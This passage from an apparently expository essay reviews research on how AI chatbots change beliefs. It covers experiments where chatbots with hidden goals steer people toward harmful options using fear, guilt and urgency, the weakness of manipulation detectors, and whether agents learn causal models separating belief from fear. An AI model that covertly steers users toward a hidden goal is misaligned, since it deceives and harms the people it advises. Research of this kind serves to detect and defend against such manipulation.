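Another language model searched the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of responses under explicit steering and 8.8% under a covert goal alone. Yet the two conditions did not differ significantly in their effects on policy opinions, petitions or donations. With about 500 people in each group, the figures for flipped opinions are still consistent with a true difference of up to about nine points.

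In finance and health, explicit steering did better than a covert goal alone on three of the four measures of belief, but on none of the measures of action. The researchers did not count cues in those conversations, so they could not tell whether extra cues caused the difference. Factors other than cues also mattered. People found the health chatbot less knowledgeable and more repetitive than the others, and when it had only a covert goal, it strengthened opinions less often than the cards did.

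The number of cues may have been a poor guide to their effect because different cues had opposite effects. In the policy conversations, appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change in belief and behavior. Disparaging an out-group and casting doubt on the people and institutions the listener relied on for information were correlated with more change in belief. These correlations are exploratory because Akbulut and colleagues tested many of them without correcting for the number of tests.

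They also don't show that fear makes people resist, since the chatbot chose when to use each cue and may have turned to fear when someone was already resisting. Suppose the warranty assistant tells the alarming story only to customers who have already declined once. The story raises their purchase rate from 10% to 20%, while 40% of the other customers buy without hearing it. In the shop's records, customers who heard the story would have bought less often than the others, even though the story made them more likely to buy.

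Even counting cues is difficult. The language model that did the counting was about 95% accurate on clear examples, but only 57% accurate on difficult ones. Its definition of an appeal to fear also required the chatbot to exaggerate or invent a danger, so a true story about a ruined kitchen would not count, however much it frightened the customer.

Results from one country may not apply elsewhere. Outcomes in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, but these comparisons combined people who had talked to the chatbot with people who had read the cards. They show that opinions and choices differed between countries, which could happen even if the chatbot affected everyone in the same way.

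### When a hidden goal is enough

An earlier experiment with 233 people also found that adding manipulative tactics made little difference. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave participants hypothetical financial or emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Participants discussed the problems with a neutral assistant, one with a hidden goal of promoting a harmful option, or one with both a hidden goal of this kind and psychological tactics such as charm, guilt and urgency.

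In the emotional problems, people shifted toward a harmful option in 42.3% of cases when the assistant had only a hidden goal, 41.5% when it also had tactics, and 12.8% when it was neutral. In the financial problems, the rate was about 60% for both manipulative assistants. It was far lower for the neutral assistant, at 28.3% according to the paper's results or 35.8% according to its abstract.

The tactics may have persuaded some people and alerted others, which could leave the totals equal. In the financial problems, 28.9% of the people whose assistant had been given tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13.2% of those whose assistant had only a hidden goal. An assistant given only a goal may also find tactics of its own, as the cues in DeepMind's second condition suggest. Sabour and colleagues therefore compared two ways of giving instructions, which may not be the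 same as comparing influence with and without emotional pressure.

Later experiments examined what happens when people learn what the chatbot is doing. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, 488 people sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. Some saw labels during the conversation that named the chatbot's tactics and hidden incentives and explained how these might affect them. Their beliefs moved 78% less toward the chatbot's objective than those of people who saw no labels. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) also found that disclosing a chatbot's intention to persuade made it less persuasive, even though each of the chatbot's messages contained about two checkable claims. Costello and colleagues found no clear loss of persuasion when they warned people, but their experiment could have missed a drop of several points.

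Even a large drop after a warning does not show that the influence worked through emotion, because someone who learns that an adviser has a hidden motive has good reason to give the advice less weight. The labels may have helped people reason about the source, resist an emotional appeal, or both.

### The tactic in the message and the process in the listener

People can respond to the same message in different ways. A statistic about failures may lead one customer to revise an estimate, frighten a second and convince a third that the assistant is an expert. A designer who cannot observe a listener's mind therefore cannot reliably identify the process at work by labeling the assistant's messages, such as by counting statistics as inference and stories as affect.

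In these experiments, evidence accounts for much of chatbots' effect on some beliefs, while friendly conversation or a list of manipulative tactics often adds little that researchers can detect. Inference is therefore a plausible explanation for much of the change in conspiracy beliefs. However, the experiments do not provide a rule for telling from a message which process was involved, especially in a sales conversation where the most relevant facts are also alarming.

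An experimenter could learn more about whether people reasoned from a chatbot's false claims by correcting the claims for a random half of those who heard them, as in the test with the warranty buyers. But even people whose opinions did not move back after the correction might have reasoned from the claims, then kept the conclusion after forgetting why they reached it.

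## Response times, bodily signals and people's own reports

Experiments that vary a chatbot's message do not measure what happens in the listener's mind. The shop could time how long each customer takes to decide, film their face, record their pulse or ask them why they bought the warranty. Each measurement is a possible proxy for belief or fear. Like the quiz about breakdowns, it needs known error rates or a second proxy, and it should be related to buying only through the hidden belief or fear.

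### Why a fast choice need not be an intuitive one

Many psychologists divide thinking into a fast, intuitive kind and a slow, deliberate kind. Concluding that a choice was intuitive because it was fast is an example of *reverse inference*, which means reasoning backwards from a measurement to the process behind it. In one influential study, Rand, Greene and Nowak found that people who decided faster gave more money to their group, and took this as a sign that people cooperate by intuition.

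Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, argued that a single process can produce such patterns, because people take longer to choose between options they like about equally. This slowing occurs in an *evidence-accumulation model*, in which a person considers one small piece of evidence after another and decides when the running total reaches a threshold. Suppose a customer starts at zero, goes up one step for each consideration in favor of the warranty and down one for each against it, and buys at +5 or declines at −5. The decision takes an average of 12 steps if 70% of the considerations favor buying, and 25 if they are evenly balanced.

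Now suppose that half the customers are keen, with 70% of considerations in favor, and half are mildly reluctant, with 40% in favor. Purchases then take 13 steps on average and refusals take 19, so buying looks like the intuitive response. If a higher price lowers both percentages by 10 points, purchases take 19 steps and refusals take 13. Yet every customer uses the same process at both prices, and for any one customer at a given price, the model predicts the same average time for both answers. The averages differ because the customers who decide fastest mostly lean toward buying at the original price and toward refusing at the higher one.

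Krajbich and colleagues produced this reversal in real people, using the game from the earlier study. Four players each receive 40 units of money and choose how many to put into a common pot. Each unit contributed pays every player 0.5 units in the original version, and 0.3 or 0.9 units in two others. The researchers had 175 people play all three versions.

| Payment to each player per unit | Average contribution | Faster half of players | Slower half of players |
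|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 25% | 14% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 43% | 53% |
| 0.9 | 63% | 70% | 58% |

The faster and slower halves contributed significantly different amounts in the versions paying 0.3 and 0.9, but not in the one paying 0.5. If cooperation were intuitive and speed indicated intuition, the faster half should have contributed more in all three versions.

The same team showed how easily a researcher could produce such a result by accident. They took data from 41 people who had each made 216 choices between $25 now and a larger sum later. Across all the choices, people took the immediate money about as quickly as they chose to wait. When the team kept only the 140 choices in which the immediate money was relatively attractive, people took it significantly faster than they chose to wait. That difference disappeared once the team accounted for how strongly each person preferred one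 option to the other.

Response time depends on how strongly a person prefers an option, which also determines what they choose. It is therefore related to buying whether or not the process differs, so it is not a simple proxy for the process. Controlling for the difficulty of the choice helps, but the measure of difficulty has to come from a model of each person's preferences.

These results don't show that people have only one way of thinking. Krajbich and colleagues note that their results don't apply directly to experiments that put people under time pressure. In a commentary on the article, Pennycook, Fugelsang and colleagues (2016) define the two kinds of thinking without mentioning speed. One starts automatically in response to a stimulus, and the other relies on working memory. The review *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics* also cites the argument that even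 the faster choices in a study may be slow enough to be deliberate.

Taking longer is also weak evidence of careful reasoning. In *Slower is not always better*, Stupple, Pitchford and colleagues (2017) timed 391 people on the Cognitive Reflection Test, three puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. Time spent correlated only weakly with correct answers.

Response times are more useful as extra data for a fitted model. *Cognitive regulation alters social and dietary choice by changing attribute representations* fitted an accumulation model to people's food choices and response times. When people were told to focus on health, healthiness affected their choices more and taste affected them less. The shop could similarly estimate how much the risk of a breakdown affects its customers' decisions. But risk could have a larger effect either because customers had learned something or because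 they were frightened.

### Reverse inference from brain activity

A brain scan might seem to give more direct access to the process. Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, used Bayes' rule to calculate how much a scan can tell us. If C means that a person is using some cognitive process and A means that a certain brain region is active, then

P(C | A) = P(A | C)P(C) / [P(A | C)P(C) + P(A | not C)P(not C)].

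Brain-scanning studies usually estimate P(A | C), how often a region is active when people use a process. Reverse inference, which means inferring the process from the activity, also requires P(A | not C), how often the region is active when people don't use the process, and P(C), how likely the process was before the scan is considered.

Poldrack estimated these quantities for language and Broca's area, a region associated with speech, using a database of published experiments. The region was active in 166 of 869 comparisons involving language (19%) and in 199 of 2,353 others (8.5%). If the odds that a task involves language are even to begin with, activity in the region raises the probability from 50% to

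0.191 × 0.5 / (0.191 × 0.5 + 0.085 × 0.5) = 0.69.

If the probability started at 20%, it would rise only to 36%. In both cases, the activity multiplies the odds by about 2.3, which is called the *Bayes factor*. By a common convention, a factor below 3 is weak evidence. A smaller region gave a factor of 4.5 and a larger one 1.7.

These estimates are rough because the database reflects what researchers chose to study and publish. It also sorted tasks into broad categories such as language, memory and reasoning. The shop would need a much narrower category, such as "raised their estimate of the breakdown rate after reading the figures".

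Later researchers have looked for patterns across the whole brain instead of activity in one region. *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping* combines many studies to find such patterns, and warns that an analysis of a single study may only detect which task people were doing. The shop would face the same problem if it trained a program to use brain activity to distinguish customers who heard the alarming story from those who heard the plain statement, because the program might learn to recognize the story rather than the fear.

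### Faces and pulses

No shop will scan its customers, but many phones and laptops have a camera pointed at the user's face. Barrett and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, set out four conditions that a facial expression must meet before anyone can infer an emotion from it:

- **Reliability:** people usually make the expression when they feel the emotion.
- **Specificity:** they rarely make it otherwise.
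- **Generalizability:** both of these hold across situations and populations.
- **Validity:** independent evidence shows that people who make the expression really are in that emotional state.

Their review found weak reliability. One analysis combined 76 studies of anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, with 4,487 participants in total. The average correlation between the strength of the expected expression and a measure of the emotion was 0.31. On average, people made the expected expression in only 22% of emotional episodes. An earlier analysis found that the expressions occurred more often than chance for every emotion tested except fear, the one the shop most needs to detect.

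The studies provide even less evidence about specificity, because most don't report how often people make an expression without feeling the emotion. Facial expressions also depend partly on social interaction. In two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, interacting with other people predicted supposedly genuine smiles better than the fighters' reported happiness did.

Common beliefs about facial expressions may come partly from deliberate poses, which customers reading a chat window have no reason to make. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, actors conveyed fear, happiness and surprise with moderate reliability and specificity, but not the ten other emotions tested.

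Other researchers are more optimistic. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* analyzed 45,231 videos of people's reactions in North America, Europe and Japan, and describes 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish emotional experiences. The two views do not fully conflict, because a pattern can be clear across thousands of videos and still be a poor guide to what one person feels.

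As with the quiz, the shop could still use a weak sign to estimate how many of its customers were frightened if it knew the sign's error rates precisely, but the research on specificity doesn't provide those rates.

An advantage of heart monitors and skin sensors is that they take readings without human judgment, but someone still has to decide what the readings mean. Barrett and colleagues found no bodily or brain measure, or combination of measures, that consistently identifies one emotion and no other. In anger, for example, the skin's electrical conductance may rise, fall or stay the same, and it can also rise in other emotions.

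Validity is the hardest condition to meet. To check whether an expression or a pulse indicates fear, researchers need to know who is frightened. They usually ask the participants, or assume that a particular film or an electric shock frightens people. Any errors in those reports or assumptions also affect the readings of a sensor calibrated against them.

### What people can report about their own choices

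In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments. When asked why they did something, people often give a plausible theory of why anyone would do it, and their answer is right if that theory happens to be right.

In their best-known demonstration, shoppers judged which of several identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. According to *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, they explained their choices by the stockings' knit, elasticity or sheerness, and denied that position had influenced them.

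Critics have questioned whether this shows a failure of introspection. According to *Stranger than Fiction*, at least three things could have happened:

- The position of a pair made it look brighter or feel softer, and the shopper correctly reported choosing it for that reason.
- The shopper didn't know the reason and unwittingly made one up.
- The shopper took "why?" as a request to justify the choice, and didn't try to identify its cause.

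*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) likewise argues that skeptical readings of the case misunderstand what introspection is supposed to reveal. A customer who says "I bought the warranty because leaks seemed likely" may be describing their belief accurately without knowing whether the failure figures or the picture of the ruined kitchen made leaks seem likely.

Nisbett and Wilson's skepticism was also narrower than is often assumed. They doubted people's accounts of causes but, as *Testing the construct validity of competing measurement approaches to probed mind-wandering reports* points out, accepted that people know their own current emotions, evaluations and plans better than observers do. The shop should therefore trust the answer to "how worried are you?" more than the answer to "did worry make you buy?". It could then estimate the effect of worry on buying with an experiment instead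 of the customer's opinion.

Recent evidence on whether people correctly report what influenced them is mixed. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), people named urgency as the main factor in whether they wanted AI help with an email, but urgency didn't predict their choices at all. The paper suggests that people named urgency because it sounds more professional than wanting to avoid effort. Similarly, customers might prefer to say that they weighed the figures than to admit that a story scared them.

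### When reports of decision weights are accurate

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025) reports much better self-knowledge in a different kind of task. Morris, Carlson and colleagues criticized earlier studies for assuming that everyone weighs all the features of each option, when many people use shortcuts. In their own experiments, people made 100 choices between two rental homes or two movies. A table described each option by nine features, such as a home's size, kitchen and nearby traffic.

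Afterwards, people rated how much each feature had mattered to them. They also said whether they had used each of three shortcuts, such as deciding by a single feature. Morris and colleagues fitted models to the choices and compared the results with these reports.

| | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, different choices for each person | Movies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
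| The same, without people who used only one feature | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| People who described their whole method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

Someone guessing would have described the method correctly about 17% of the time. The accuracy of the weights surprised decision scientists. When the team described the homes task to 147 of them, they predicted an average correlation of 0.44.

People might have worked out their weights by remembering what they chose, without inner access to the process. To test this, the researchers showed each person's choices to an observer, who was paid for accuracy. The observers' average correlations were about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for movies, well below those of the people who made the choices. This suggests that people had some private knowledge of how they chose, though it could have come from long familiarity with their own tastes.

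The task made self-knowledge easier than a sales chat would. The features were listed in a table, the instructions told people to pay attention to how they were choosing, and nobody was trying to persuade them. The accuracy of the fitted weights also depends on the models, so the correlations compare people's reports with another estimate, not with the process itself.

People's reports were less accurate for influences they may not notice. In a conference paper, *Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making?* (2025), Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues gave 727 people tasks designed to produce 11 well-known biases, such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects an estimate. People then reported whether and how each bias had influenced them. These reports correlated with the actual influence at 0.3 to 0.45. People therefore have some awareness of such influences,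 but their reports leave most of the variation between people unexplained.

Even a fully accurate report of decision weights would not separate inference from affect. Suppose a customer correctly says that the risk of a breakdown mattered most. Evidence may have raised their estimate of the risk, or fear may have led them to give more weight to an unchanged estimate. To tell these apart, the shop would have to ask about the estimate and the fear separately, before and after the message.

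### Why people keep the default

A *default* is the option that takes effect if a person does nothing, such as a warranty that the shop has already added to the basket. Defaults often have large effects, and researchers have proposed three main explanations. Each suggests a different test:

| Explanation | What a customer might think | A change that should weaken the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Implied recommendation | "The shop must think I need this" | Say that a coin toss chose the default |
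| Shifted reference point | "I'd be giving up my protection" | Ask for reasons to decline first |
| Saved effort | Very little | Require a click for either answer |

A default can act as an implied recommendation, which customers treat as evidence of what the shop knows. It can also shift their reference point so that declining feels like a loss, which may involve emotion or just a different comparison. And it can save them effort, which involves neither inference nor emotion. A shop that measured only customers' beliefs would therefore be wrong to attribute the rest of the default's effect to emotion.

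The measurements in this section do little to separate the three explanations. Customers may accept a default warranty quickly because they trust the shop, already want the warranty or can't be bothered to change the default. A calm face is compatible with all three. Asking for reasons has the same problem as it did with the stockings, since few people will say they bought something because the box was already ticked.

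In *Partitioning Default Effects*, Dinner, Johnson and colleagues (2011) asked people to imagine that a builder had fitted their home with either traditional or energy-saving light bulbs and would swap them at no cost. People wrote down their thoughts as they considered the choice, a method called *thought-listing*. They were more likely to choose whichever bulb was already in place, and they tended to think of its advantages earlier and more often. The order and balance of these thoughts statistically accounted for part of the default's effect. Saving effort is an unlikely explanation because swapping was free.

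This doesn't establish that the thoughts carried the effect. The researchers randomized the default but not the thoughts, so the analysis depends on the usual assumption that nothing else influenced both the thoughts and the choice. Someone who had already decided to keep the bulbs might list reasons for keeping them, even if they wrote the list before announcing the decision.

Stronger evidence comes from a further experiment in which the researchers changed the order in which people considered the two options. The default then had less effect, so the order of people's thoughts probably plays a causal role. But being told to think about the other bulb first could also hint that it deserves attention, and the experiment doesn't determine how much an ordinary default works by changing people's thoughts. It also doesn't fully separate the two remaining explanations, since "These bulbs save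 money" might come to mind because the bulbs are already installed or because the builder seems to favor them.

### Whether several weak measures make a strong one

Combining measurements can help a great deal if their errors are independent. For example, a sign of fear might have a Bayes factor of about 2.3, the same as activity in Broca's area had for language. Starting from even odds, one such sign would raise the probability of fear to 69%, two would raise it to 84% and three to 92%.

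These figures assume that, among calm customers, a false alarm on one measure doesn't make a false alarm on another more likely. But pulse, skin conductance and widened eyes may all respond to general arousal, which could come from excitement about the new machine or from fear. If all three accurately measured arousal and nothing else, the second and third would add no information and the probability would stay at 69%, though the shop might mistake their agreement for confirmation.

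Agreement between different kinds of measurement also needs careful interpretation, as an example from moral psychology shows. Greene and colleagues scanned people considering dilemmas such as whether to push one person off a bridge to save several others, and inferred emotion from the brain regions that were active. People also took longer to approve of such acts than to reject them, which Poldrack cites as converging evidence of emotional conflict. But on Krajbich and colleagues' account, if most people reject the act, approving will be slower whatever the process. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* adds that the brain evidence is weak because the regions involved serve many functions.

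Combining a measurement with an experiment is more promising, because the two fail for different reasons. The shop could correct the failure figures for a random half of customers, then ask all customers to estimate the risk and rate how worried they are. If the correction lowered the estimates and purchases but left worry unchanged, inference would be a much better explanation than fear. This result would be misleading only if customers' worry changed without their reporting it, or if the correction discouraged buying through something other than inference or fear.

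None of these combinations solves the problem if the influence changes the reports themselves. *Mental AI* (2026) describes how this can happen when a system infers someone's mental state, acts on the inference and later checks its accuracy against that person's report. The report may agree with the inference because the inference was right, because the system's response changed how the person felt, or because the response changed how they described themselves.

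Suppose half of the shop's customers are worried, and a useless detector labels a random half of all customers as worried. Its labels match what customers say 50% of the time. The assistant then tells everyone labeled as worried that they sound anxious, and 40% of the calm customers in that group start describing themselves as worried. The labels now match the reports 60% of the time, even though they are still random.

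The shop could expose this error by recording the detector's labels for some randomly chosen customers without letting the assistant act on them. Among these customers, the match would still be 50%. This safeguard doesn't work when customers get their explanation from the message. If the assistant tells every customer that sensible buyers look at the failure figures, people who bought out of fear may sincerely say the figures convinced them.

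## How well AI systems infer what is going on in a person's mind

The shop could give its chat logs, response times, sensor readings and survey answers to an AI system and train it to predict what customers will do. Whether the system could then tell a purchase based on evidence from one made out of fear depends on which of three abilities it has acquired:

- *Predicting behavior* means forecasting what people will do in situations like those in the data, such as how many customers will buy after the alarming story.
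- *Predicting interventions* means forecasting what people will do after someone deliberately changes something, such as correcting the failure figures, even if the data contain no such change.
- *Separating the routes* means having one internal variable that follows what the customer believes and another that follows how frightened they are.

A path-specific objective that permits inference and excludes affect requires the separate variables.

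Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, similarly distinguish a predictor, a representation and a causal model, and object to researchers calling all three "world models". They also explain that a forecast from past data is valid for an intervention only if the agent chose its past actions at random or the data include everything that influenced both the action and the outcome.

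If the assistant had told the story mainly to customers who already seemed worried, a system trained on its records could predict sales accurately as long as the assistant kept choosing customers the same way. The system's predictions would be wrong once the assistant told the story to everyone.

### Agents that adapt must learn causes

An agent may have to learn more than how to predict. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent must have learned a causal model of its surroundings if it performs well after a wide enough range of changes to them. In their example, a doctor moves to a ward where the patients have received a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. The doctor can't experiment on these patients, so good decisions depend on knowing how the treatment, diseases and symptoms affect one another.

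In the theorem, the agent makes a single decision and tries to maximize a known utility. Each change replaces one variable's value with another, regardless of the other variables' values, and changes can also occur at random with fixed probabilities. The agent knows which change has happened but gets no practice in the changed world.

The proof recovers the causal model by finding the point at which the agent's best decision switches. Suppose an assistant has to guess whether each customer who hears the story will buy the warranty, and scores a point for each correct guess. If it knows that 40% buy, it should always guess "no". Now suppose the shop makes the warranty compulsory for a random share of customers, without saying which. As that share rises, "yes" eventually becomes the better guess. Even if the assistant never reports a probability, an observer who sees it switch when the share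 reaches one sixth can work out that 60% of the other customers decline, because 5/6 × 0.6 = 1/2.

Richens and Everitt show that, except in rare, finely tuned cases, optimal decisions after all such changes determine the causal diagram and its probabilities for every variable that affects the utility. Nearly optimal decisions determine only an approximation, which may omit weak causal links.

The theorem allows for variables that are hidden from the agent, so an assistant that performed well whatever happened to customers' beliefs and fears would need a model of both. But the theorem assumes good performance after changes to every relevant variable, including the hidden ones, and the shop can't set a customer's fear directly. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that anyone can build such an agent. Richens and Everitt point out that if the training data don't determine the causal model, the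 agent can't learn the model and therefore can't adapt.

Even this model may not contain what a designer needs, because it predicts the result of every intervention but not how one person's reactions to two different messages are related. The steady and swap models in the earlier coin example have the same diagram and the same probabilities, so a perfectly adaptable agent would not need to know which was true. The agent's model would therefore be enough for a strict designer who assumes cross-world independence, but not for one who permits fear to inform reasoning.

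The original proof also excludes tasks in which the agent's decision affects the utility by changing the environment, as a sales assistant's message does. Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result to such tasks in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (2025). Their earlier workshop paper, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (2025), describes an algorithm for recovering the causal model from the agent's decisions. It requires a list of all the variables, and the probabilities for those that the decision directly affects. In the warranty diagram, those variables are belief and fear, so the shop would have to supply the information it wanted to learn.

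### Agents that reach many goals

A later theorem considers an agent that can pursue many goals in one environment, rather than one goal in many environments. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that if the agent succeeds often enough at goals with many steps, one can work out from its decisions how the environment responds to each action.

The proof gives the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. For example, an assistant that is about to tell the story to 100 customers could choose between "at most k of them buy" and "more than k of them buy". If it switches from the second goal to the first when k reaches about 40, the purchase rate must be about 40%. If P is the true probability of a result, n the number of steps in the longest goals, and δ the agent's largest failure rate relative to the best possible agent, the error in the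 recovered probability is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

With P = 0.4 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 7 percentage points for goals of 101 steps and 2 points for goals of 1,001 steps. In an experiment with a randomly generated 20-state environment, Richens and colleagues recovered a fairly accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

An agent that pursues only immediate results doesn't need such a model. For example, an assistant trying to make a sale now only has to know which message is most likely to work, and an observer may not be able to tell from its choice whether that message sells to 10% or 40% of customers.

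Richens and colleagues note that even a model that supports long plans doesn't have to capture which variable causes which when they change in the same step. An agent could therefore reach all its goals without knowing whether fear had shaped belief or belief had shaped fear. A strict designer may need to know this, because the effect is identifiable if fear influences belief, but not if belief influences fear, which makes belief a recanting witness.

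### Why selling does not force an agent to separate belief from fear

The agent in that theorem can see the complete state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the proof to agents that see only part of that state and sometimes act at random. The result seems to imply that an agent must understand hidden states even if they all look the same to it.

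Cifuentes explains that this happens because the goals still refer to the hidden states, so the agent may achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, as when an assistant is rewarded for recorded sales, the agent can be optimal without knowing the hidden world.

Suppose such an assistant learns to predict sales perfectly for 50 messages, at any price and for any mix of customers. It could do this by storing how well each message sells to each kind of customer at each price. These predictions would be the same whether a message worked through belief or fear, so the assistant would not need to represent the two separately.

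The shop could also correct its figures after some sales and ask the assistant to predict how many customers will keep the warranty. Two stories might each sell warranties to 40% of customers, but after a correction 35% might keep them in one case and 12% in the other. To predict this, the assistant would have to learn how much of each story's effect a correction undoes. That amount is a closer measure of the inference route, but it would also include customers who cancelled because the correction annoyed them. The assistant would learn to separate the routes only as far as its predictions required.

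### What causal representation learning guarantees

*Causal representation learning* tries to recover separate hidden variables, and the causal links between them, from raw measurements such as images or text. Data alone can't achieve this. Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* that if one set of hidden variables reproduces the data, any reversible recoding of those variables does so equally well. Anderson used the same construction to show that rival theories of mental imagery could predict the same behavior.

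Interventions narrow the possibilities. Suppose the shop has many measurements of each customer, all of them determined by belief and fear through a polynomial formula. Under Ahuja and colleagues' assumptions, each variable that their method learns must then have the form

a × belief + e × fear + c,

where a, e and c are unknown numbers. Now suppose the shop has a second set of data in which something has fixed every customer's fear at the same level while their beliefs still vary. The method looks for a learned variable that stays constant throughout this second set. If a were not zero, the variable would change with belief, so it must be e × fear + c.

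This variable has an unknown scale and starting point, and if e is negative, it measures calm instead of fear. With a similar data set for each hidden variable, the method can recover them all, but it doesn't label them. *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (2023) explains that some ambiguity of this kind is unavoidable in its setting because nobody observes the hidden variables.

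Other results use different interventions. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023) covers pairs of interventions, each of which disconnects a variable from its causes. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) allows milder changes that can affect several variables at once, which is more realistic for people.

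| Interventions on the hidden variables | What remains unknown | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Fix each variable at a value | Which variable is which, shift and scale | Ahuja and colleagues |
| Disconnect each variable from its causes, with linear causal links | Which variable is which, and scale | *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* |
| Disconnect each variable from its causes in two ways | Which variable is which, and a reversible recoding of each | *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* |
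| Weaken or alter causal links, several at a time | Which variable is which, and mixing with some of its causes | Ng and colleagues |

Kori and Russo suggest judging an ambiguity by whether it affects the task. For a path-specific objective, an unknown shift or scale doesn't matter, because holding 2 × fear + 5 at its baseline level also holds fear at its baseline. Confusing fear with inference would be a serious error, because the designer would then permit influence through fear and exclude influence through inference. The shop could label the two variables if it knew which intervention had acted on fear alone, but experiments on a mediator already need that assumption.

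Mixing is also a serious problem. In Ng and colleagues' result, a recovered variable can remain mixed with one of its causes if that cause also directly affects everything the variable directly affects. Fear meets this condition in the diagram where it influences belief and both influence the purchase. The method would recover fear on its own, but its "belief" variable could still be a mixture of belief and fear. An agent that let this variable respond to the message could then get credit for frightening people.

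The shop would also need interventions on both variables. Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022) proved in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* that, in a fully linear model, one intervention on each hidden variable is enough to identify the model. They also proved that if any variable lacks an intervention, different models can fit the data equally well.

Finally, these methods assume that the measurements fully determine the hidden variables. A record of purchases clearly does not, and a video of the customer's face probably would not either, since facial expressions are an unreliable sign of fear.

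Even when the measurements are good enough, the methods can need many interventions. Ahuja and colleagues tested theirs on computer-generated images of two balls, with the balls' coordinates as the hidden variables. The recovered variables scored 33 to 43 out of 100 for their match with the true ones after one intervention on each coordinate, and 81 to 88 after nine on each.

### Predicting how a conversation changes beliefs

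Tests on real people mostly measure how well a system predicts behavior. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026) introduced PUPPET, a data set for which 1,035 people in the US and UK asked GPT-4o for everyday advice. In some conversations, the researchers had given the chatbot a hidden goal, either harmful or beneficial. For example, someone who asked whether to start investing might talk to a chatbot that secretly promoted spending. Before and after the conversation, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a related statement.

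Shen and colleagues then gave four language models each transcript and the person's first rating, and asked them to predict the second. The correlation between predicted and actual change ranged from 0.38 to 0.46. Adding the person's demographics and personality scores didn't consistently help.

These correlations are well above chance, but the predictions were not accurate for individuals. The best model's typical error was about 20 points, compared with about 22 for predicting the average change for everyone (roughly the standard deviation of the changes). Some of a model's correlation could also come from the first rating alone, because someone who starts at 95 has much more room to move down than up. The four models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 70B and DeepSeek V3.1, and newer models may do better.

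Detectors of manipulation did much worse. Shen and colleagues used GPT-4o to apply several published tests for deception, manipulative tactics and unethical persuasion, and compared the scores with how far each person's rating moved. Nearly all the correlations were between −0.05 and 0.04. The exception was a general score for the chatbot's persuasiveness, which correlated at 0.14. This fits the earlier finding that the number of manipulative cues in a message poorly predicts its effect.

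The experiment tests only how well the models predict behavior, in the form of a reported rating. The models read conversations that had already taken place and didn't have to predict the effect of a different conversation. A model could also predict a change in belief correctly without identifying whether evidence or fear had caused it.

### Centaur and its critics

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz et al., 2025) describes Centaur, a single model built to predict human choices across many psychology experiments. Binz and colleagues further trained a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of people who were not in its training data better than specialized psychological models did in almost every experiment.

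Centaur also made good predictions when the researchers changed a task's story or structure, such as by replacing the spaceships in a version of the two-step task with magic carpets. This is some evidence that it can predict the effects of interventions, although the new tasks closely resembled ones in its training data.

Critics dispute whether Centaur captures the process behind people's choices. Bowers and colleagues reported that it could recall as many as 256 digits in a memory test where people typically recall about seven. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025), Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur's behavior differed systematically from people's when it generated its own sequence of choices instead of predicting a person's next choice.

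Centaur can predict a person's next choice partly by continuing the pattern of their earlier choices, which may explain why it can do well at one task and badly at the other. Even a perfect match to a person's behavior would not show which process produced it, since habit and planning can produce similar behavior in the two-step task. Centaur's training does not require it to have separate variables for habit and planning, or for inference and affect.

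### Estimating preferences and emotions

Carroll and colleagues (2022) came closer to what an agent with a path-specific objective would need. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, they tested whether a model trained on records of users' clicks could predict the effect of an intervention, by having it estimate how a new recommender would change users' preferences before the recommender was deployed.

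The researchers could check the estimates because the users were simulated, with known preferences, and the researchers had written the rule by which preferences produced clicks. With real users, an error in the assumed rule could look like a change in preference, for example if users click the right-hand button out of habit. Preferences can also shift through either inference or affect, so even a correct estimate would not show which one caused the shift.

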